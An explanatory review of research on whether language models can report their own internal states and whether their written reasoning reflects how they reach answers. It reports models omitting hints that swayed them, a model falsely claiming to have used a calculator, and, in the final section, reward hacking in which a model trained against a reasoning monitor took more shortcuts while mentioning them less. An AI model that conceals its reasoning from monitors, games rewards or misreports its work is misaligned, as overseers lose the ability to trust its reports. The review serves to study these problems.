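In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can locate a concept injected into their activations, which requires more than noticing that something is odd. The model sees ten labelled words, and the researchers inject a concept into the activation at one of them or at none. The model then has to identify the word or answer "none". Only the first token of its answer counts, so it cannot use its own text as a clue. Across different kinds of labels, three models chose the right position in 44% to 66% of trials with an injection, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. They correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of trials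 without one. The researchers had chosen concepts that the models located well in earlier trials, so these rates would probably be lower for concepts in general.

The relevant parts in this task were *attention heads*, which carry information from one token to another. Zou and colleagues found a group of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers that influence whether the model reports a position. One or two "router heads" in a later layer influence which position it reports. When the gate heads received values from an injection at one word and the router heads received values from an injection at a second word, the model usually reported the position of the second word. Resetting the gate heads suppressed the report even when the router heads still carried the location.

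Singh and colleagues' program could not find the position by checking the size of an activation, because models did worse than chance at finding it when random patterns of the same size were injected. Zou and colleagues also reject the contrast between detecting an anomaly and introspecting. They count detecting a change to one's own activations as introspective if the report meets Lindsey's criteria. But a more elaborate program could detect a disturbance with one part and pass on its location with another, without representing either as a fact about itself. The experiments explain much of how the report depends on the altered state, but leave open whether the computation is second-order.

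### When a probe knows more than the answer

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) used a similar task to compare what a model reports with what a *probe*, a simple classifier, can decode from its activations. The model reads nine short, numbered sentences while the researchers add a pattern to the activations for one of them, then says which sentence they altered. The probe is trained to find the altered sentence from the model's activation just before it answers.

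The researchers tested versions of OLMo 3 32B from different points in its training. For the main comparison, they injected a pattern four times the size of a typical activation at layer 0, the first of 64.

| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens of text | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, a probe could decode the location almost perfectly, but the model could not report it at all, so most of the later change was in the model's ability to use the information in an answer. That change may not have been an improvement in introspection. The early model may have seen too little text to follow the question, and it had none of the hundreds of labelled examples used to train the probe.

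A probe also found the altered sentence 37.2% of the time before any training, when the network's weights were still random. In a separate test of random networks without a question, a probe could still do better than chance after another 256 tokens of text. A disturbance leaves traces in later activations simply because of how the network is built. The model's success after training may depend on such a trace, which would tell us little about whether it could report how it solved a problem. Comparing the model with the probe also does not show that the model's answer relies on the same information as the probe.

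The result depends heavily on the layer where the change is injected. When the researchers injected it at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the released model's accuracy at locating the change fell from 89.6% to 37.7%. A shortage of remaining layers is an unlikely explanation, since 57 were left after layer 6. The model may treat a change at layer 0 like an odd word in the text, because it comes so soon after the words enter the network. If so, good performance there would be closer to reading than to introspection.

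Macar and colleagues found that reliable yes-or-no detection requires preference training, which the released base model had not received. The two findings are compatible because a model can choose the most likely of nine sentences without deciding whether anything happened.

### Predicting one's own answers

Injections are artificial, and a model that can report them might still be unable to report anything about its ordinary behaviour. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of the answers they would give to a prompt, without giving those answers. Each model predicted these features better than a second model could, even when the second model had been trained on the first model's answers. This is the advantage over observers that Nisbett and Wilson required of self-reports.

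Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, point out a limitation that Binder and colleagues had acknowledged, which is that the model might silently work out its answer and then report the feature it was asked about. A person can similarly predict which of two films they would choose by choosing one. An outsider can't do this for them, so they have privileged access, but the prediction doesn't explain why they prefer that film.

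Song and colleagues set a higher standard. As Singh and colleagues describe it, a self-report must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. A self-report that beats one outside method could still fall short because another method might do better, and Song and colleagues show that some apparent successes fail this test. They also found that some smaller models had no special insight into their own knowledge of language. A model might meet the standard by simulating its answer, so the standard addresses privileged access more than the question of reasons.

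### Reporting the weights behind a decision

Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models can accurately report why they make their choices by training new preferences into GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. For each of 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing a flat, they assigned random weights between –100 and 100 to five attributes of the options. They then trained the models on 50 of each character's choices. The examples didn't include the weights, so a model could learn that Macbeth prefers low ceilings, for instance, only from the flats he picked.

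The researchers used each model's later choices to estimate the weights it had learned, then asked it in separate conversations how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The models could not have inferred the weights from their earlier choices, because those choices were not in the conversation. Common sense would not have helped them much, since the original models' answers correlated with the learned weights at only 0.10 and –0.01.

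Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the best results for people judging imaginary homes. This training also helped the models report preferences that nobody had instilled. For characters that had not appeared in training, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini.

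These reports are accurate, but that doesn't show they are grounded. Learning to choose low ceilings for Macbeth could have taught the model, as a side effect, to say that Macbeth likes low ceilings. Training would then have produced both the statement and the choices, without the statement depending on the process that makes the choices. Plunkett and colleagues therefore do not claim that their models introspect.

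Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for a shared process inside a model. They trained Qwen3 32B on choices of the same kind, without training it to report anything, and saved it at intervals. Early in training, its choices followed the intended weights closely (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports hardly matched its choices (0.25). Later, the correlation between its choices and the intended weights had risen only to 0.92, while the correlation between its reports and its choices had risen to 0.83.

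The later version stored the preferences about five or six layers earlier in the network. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the processes that put information into words can use a preference only if it is available early enough. To test this, they took a smaller model that normally gave inaccurate reports and trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers. Its reports became markedly more accurate. On this evidence, two models that make nearly the same choices can differ in what they can report because they store the same information in different layers.

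The researchers then made 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported. They measured how much each part of the newly trained components contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two sets of contributions were more alike in the models that reported more accurately, with an average similarity of 0.34 compared with 0.08. This is better evidence of grounding than a correlation between answers, although at a similarity of 0.34 the two processes could still differ considerably. It also applies only to preferences the researchers had trained into the models.

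### Having another model describe the activations

A model's own report may be incomplete or wrong, so researchers have also trained second models, called *verbalizers*, to describe its activations in words. A verbalizer is an outside observer, so its description shows at most what can be decoded from the activations. Even that is uncertain, because activations contain much of the input text, and the verbalizer might reconstruct that text and answer from it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this problem text inversion.

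Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two verbalizers on questions such as which currency a country uses. The better one answered 64% correctly from the activations of a Llama model and 61% from those of a Ministral model. When given the text instead of the activations, these models scored 64% and 68%. Li and colleagues then taught a model facts about the tastes of invented people. The verbalizers, which had not been trained on these facts, answered none of the questions correctly. When only the verbalizer had learned such facts, it sometimes included them in its descriptions of a model that had not learned them.

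Later verbalizers have done better on a more tightly controlled test. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) examined a model trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, and their verbalizer revealed the word. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar test in which three models with different secret words read the same text. The verbalizer gave three different answers, which text inversion cannot explain because the text was the same each time.

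That verbalizer was part of a *natural language autoencoder*, a method that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). The verbalizer turns an activation into a description, and another model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both models are trained to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. In the paper's experiments, the rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

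Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that this rewards descriptions for identifying an activation, whether or not they are true. A false description would do just as well if it reliably accompanied the right activation, as a nickname can identify someone without describing them. The descriptions do contain false claims about the text, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that they can also be right about what the model is doing. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, a description of its activation suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

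Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether such descriptions contain information that a model cannot report from reading the text itself. They had Qwen3 8B judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text. Its activations apparently contained information that it did not use when asked directly. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the information was already in the text, and the descriptions helped because Qwen was worse at inferring the answers from it.

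Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether descriptions reveal why a model gave a wrong answer. They marked the correct options in 30 multiple-choice questions, marked a wrong option in the next one, and removed that misleading mark to see whether Qwen's answer changed. Better training methods and longer training did little to help the descriptions show which errors the mark had caused. Karvonen and colleagues found that several methods of reading activations were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

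## Written reasoning and later explanations in language models

Most people who want to know how a language model reached an answer cannot inspect its activations, so they read what it wrote. That text may be a *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, or an explanation it gives afterwards when asked. The text a model has already written becomes part of its input for what it writes next, so the answer can depend on an intermediate result in the chain of thought. A later explanation cannot have contributed to the answer. It can be accurate only if the model has some other access to how it produced the answer, or guesses well.

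### Two ways to add 36 and 59

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, added 36 and 59 when it had to answer in one word. They broke the computation into features and followed how these influenced one another and the answer. Two groups of features worked in parallel. One estimated the size of the sum, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to give "near 92". The other used only the last digits, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The correct sum, 95, is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

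When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method that children learn at school.

| | What the researchers traced | What the model described |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | 6 + 9 ends in 5 | 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1 |
| Size of the sum | About 36 plus about 60 is near 92 | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 tens |
| Answer | The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95 | 9 tens and 5 ones make 95 |

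Both methods are correct and both use the last digits, but the description leaves out the estimate and includes a carried 1 that plays no part in the computation the researchers traced. To check their interpretation of the last-digit feature, the researchers also tested it in a list of citations, where the model was using it to work out a journal's year of publication. When they replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

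Training could easily produce this mismatch. A model learns by predicting text. The correct continuation of "36 + 59 =" is 95, so training strengthens whatever internal procedure gives 95. The likely continuation of a question about how someone added two numbers is the school method, because that is how the people who wrote the training text explain addition. Nothing in training compares the explanation with the procedure, so a model can become very good at both adding and explaining addition without either skill depending on the other. Its explanation will then resemble human confabulation.

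This is one example, and the tracing method captures only part of what a model computes, so it could have missed a carried 1. A stronger test would be to alter the estimate inside the model and check whether the explanation changes.

### Written steps as an external store

Suppose the model had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before giving its answer. The words would be the same, but the model could read back the 15 and the carried 1 when writing the tens digit. The text would act as an external store, like working on paper, which is probably why written steps make a model less dependent on its J-space.

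A model may not use its written steps even when it could. Researchers can test this by editing the text. If they change the 15 to 17 and the model then answers 97, the answer depended on the written step. If it still answers 95, it worked out the sum in some other way. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) added mistakes to models' reasoning or paraphrased it. The models relied heavily on the text in some tasks and made little use of it in others. Reasoning is called *faithful* if it matches the process that produced the answer. On most of the tasks, the larger and more capable models were less faithful, perhaps because they could do more of the reasoning without writing it down.

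A model can write out its reasoning before its answer without deriving the answer from that reasoning. The Anthropic researchers who studied addition also traced three chains of thought by the same model. When it needed the square root of 0.64, it computed the square root of 64, as its written reasoning implied. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it could not compute, it wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none and seems to have guessed. In another attempt at the cosine, a person had suggested an answer to the whole problem, and the model worked backward from that answer to choose steps that would lead to it.

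### Planting a hint

Tracing a computation takes a lot of work, so most researchers use a simpler test. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to an option it didn't choose. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. They can put the same question to the same model with and without the hint, whereas Nisbett and Wilson could detect the influence of a stocking's position only by comparing groups of choices.

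In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of language models' written reasoning. According to *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built sets of similar cases that differed in some biasing feature, which affected the models' answers but did not appear in any of the reasoning. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises the result as models giving other justifications for answers that came from superficial cues. The models tested predate *reasoning models*, which developers train to write long chains of thought before they answer.

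Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the test with three kinds of hint: a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favoured an option, a hidden-looking tag that listed the answer, and a pattern of black squares marking the right option in earlier examples. When three small models switched answers, at least 80% of their chains of thought did not mention the hint. Almost none mentioned the tag or the squares. With a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a reasoning model, Qwen3 32B, the share that did not mention the hint was as low as 65% on one set of questions. In 2025, James Chua and Owain Evans had also found reasoning models more open about hints. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training, though the only hints were opinions about the answer.

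These percentages are less exact than they look, because another language model usually decides whether the reasoning mentions the hint. When Zaman and Srivastava compared their automatic judge with human labels, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. These errors roughly cancel in the overall rate. If the judge reported 20 mentions in 100 chains of thought, about 7 would be real, out of a true total of about 23. But the judge is unreliable on individual cases. *Lie to Me* also describes a comparison by Young, in which three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave faithfulness rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

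Models can also give misleading reasons when nobody has planted a hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild*, asked models questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" The models sometimes answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a coherent argument each time, though at least one of the arguments must be wrong. The researchers attribute this to a bias towards one answer, which the model found reasons to support.

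### Whether an unmentioned hint makes the reasoning unfaithful

People increasingly rely on chains of thought as explanations. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that a quarter of the papers they surveyed, including 16 of 42 on medical AI, treated chains of thought as a way to make a model interpretable. Barez and colleagues argue that this is a mistake because the text often differs from the model's real decision process.

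Zaman and Srivastava reply that leaving out an influence makes an explanation incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful, because a few sentences cannot include everything that happens at once in a model's computation. They tested this by having models attempt the same question repeatedly. If an explanation omits the hint only because it is selective, some of the model's other attempts should mention it. With the professor's opinion as the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it was close to 90% for one small model, Gemma 3 4B, but stayed below 50% for the other two. Extra attempts made little difference with the tag or the squares.

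The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it appears. A model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its attempts would mention it at least once in 16 attempts about 89% of the time, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. Someone who read only one of that model's chains of thought would usually learn nothing about the hint. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge the concern that their measure picks out favourable attempts, but reply that chance alone would not explain why repeated sampling helped with the professor hint and not with the others. That difference suggests that a model treats a person's advice as worth discussing, but it also means that the omission of the other hints was systematic.

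A further experiment is more persuasive. It separates the effect of the hint itself from the effect of the reasoning that the model wrote after seeing it. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer:

direct effect = p(question with hint, original reasoning) − p(question without hint, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(question without hint, hinted reasoning) − p(question without hint, original reasoning)

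The original reasoning is what the model wrote without a hint, and the hinted reasoning is what it wrote with one, including only texts that never mention the hint. Suppose that p is 10% with neither change, 30% when the researcher adds only the hint, and 35% when they swap only the reasoning. The direct effect is then 20 percentage points and the indirect effect is 25. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the measured indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on every set of questions. The written reasoning therefore helped to produce the answer, rather than only justifying a decision already made.

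It was still an incomplete account of why the model chose that answer. A reader would learn which arguments led to option B, but not that the professor's opinion had led the model to those arguments. Professor Moody's explanation of a low mark is incomplete in the same way, because it leaves out how his mood affected his view of the essay.

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (METR, 2025) raises two other objections. METR, which evaluates AI models, had repeated a test that Anthropic used on its own models. First, a model answering a multiple-choice question may reach the hinted option by guessing, in which case the hint had no influence for it to disclose. Second, the usual hints are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything, just as a person can add 3 and 4 without showing any working. METR found that models could state the answer implied by a tag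 or a professor's remark with at least 99% confidence when they had to reply at once.

This second objection explains why a model might leave the hint out, but it does not make the text a better explanation. If the professor's remark changed the answer, an explanation of that change has to mention the remark, even if using it took little work.

### When the answer needs written steps

METR then made the clues harder. It used mathematics problems with whole-number answers, so that guessing was very unlikely to work, and chose ones the model had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer had to come from the clue. In one of the more elaborate of the 131 clues, an email contained a riddle about a donkey that eats 3 inches of pasta and leaves 8, and a reply explained that adding 4 to the solution gives the target answer. The model had to work out that the pasta was 11 inches long and the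 target was 15. METR treated a clue as requiring written steps if the model gave the clue's answer a probability of 1% or less when it had to reply at once.

Across 21,272 runs with clues of this kind, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B. They often ignored the clues by default, so METR used a rather unnatural prompt to make them use the clues. That prompt may also have made the models more willing to discuss the clues.

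Whether a chain of thought counts as faithful depends on the standard used. METR counted one as faithful if it showed every major step or acknowledged the clue. In one of METR's invented examples, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it had a dream about multiplying 8 by 2, gets 16, adds 7 and answers 23. This passes because it includes all the arithmetic, even though the dream is false. When METR instead required the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. Written reasoning can therefore show accurately how a model computed an answer while misstating why it did that computation.

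Readers may be able to tell that a model used a clue even when its written reasoning never acknowledges it. METR gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem and the reasoning but not the clue, and asked whether the answer came from a genuine solution. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the cases in which a model had used a clue and 96.2% of the genuine solutions. It did almost as well when the clue was simple enough to use without any written steps. Some of this success may have come from recognising very hard problems, because the clue cases all involved problems that the model being tested could not solve, while the other cases involved problems that it sometimes could.

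In other experiments, the text had less of an advantage. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes work by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which a probe read a model's activations before it had written any reasoning. The probe predicted whether the model would use a hint, and it was as accurate as a language model that read the whole chain of thought. A probe applied after the reasoning was more accurate than that language model. The early prediction does not show that the outcome was already settled, since the probe might have detected features of a question that make the model more likely to use a hint. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) applies a projection like the Jacobian lens at each written token and trains a classifier on the results to detect where the text and the computation differ.

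The newest tests of hints support METR's main finding. Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, extended an experiment that Emmons and colleagues had run only on Google's Gemini models. They gave 11 models from six developers difficult science questions that each model could usually answer, along with a hint towards a wrong option. The simple hint stated the option. A complex hint might number the letters from A = 0 and give the answer as (X + D) mod 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4 and points to C.

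Dhoot and Hao measured how often a model followed the hint without mentioning it, and subtracted how often it chose the same wrong option with no hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two of the models to 38 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it was never more than 5, because the models mostly ignored these hints and showed the decoding when they did follow one. A model might have ignored a hint because it could not decode it, or because it was less inclined to follow a wrong answer that it had to work out. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

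If models wrote out only the steps they needed, they would conceal a hint whenever they could decode it without writing. Dhoot and Hao tested this with further puzzles, comparing how well each model decoded them with and without written reasoning. The need for written steps depended on the model as well as the task. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could do multi-digit multiplications without written steps that most of the others could not. Yet concealment did not exceed 30% for any combination of model and puzzle, and it was hardly related to whether the model needed to write. Models apparently often show work that they could have skipped. They may have concealed simple hints more because a hint that states the answer outright leaves no work to show.

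### Penalising what a model writes

Dhoot and Hao warn that models might lose this habit if developers trained them against a monitor that reads their reasoning. During training, a model may learn to earn a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly, which researchers call *reward hacking*. If a developer penalises reasoning that mentions such shortcuts, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it, and only the second lets it keep the high score.

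Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which the scoring process had access to the model's written reasoning and so put direct pressure on it. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of words related to hacking, fell by 61%. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

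Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 silently and 89 openly. If shortcuts increased as much as the signs of them did, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 silent and 80 open. Someone who counted only the words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by a quarter. In a comparable run where the scoring process no longer had access to the model's reasoning, the amount of talk about hacking stayed about the same, so pressure on the reasoning probably caused the silence. The result comes from a single small run outside any production model, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

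A penalty should have less effect on steps that a task requires, because a model that left them out would get the answer wrong. The model could still write those steps in a form that people cannot follow, but Dhoot and Hao's experiments did not test this.
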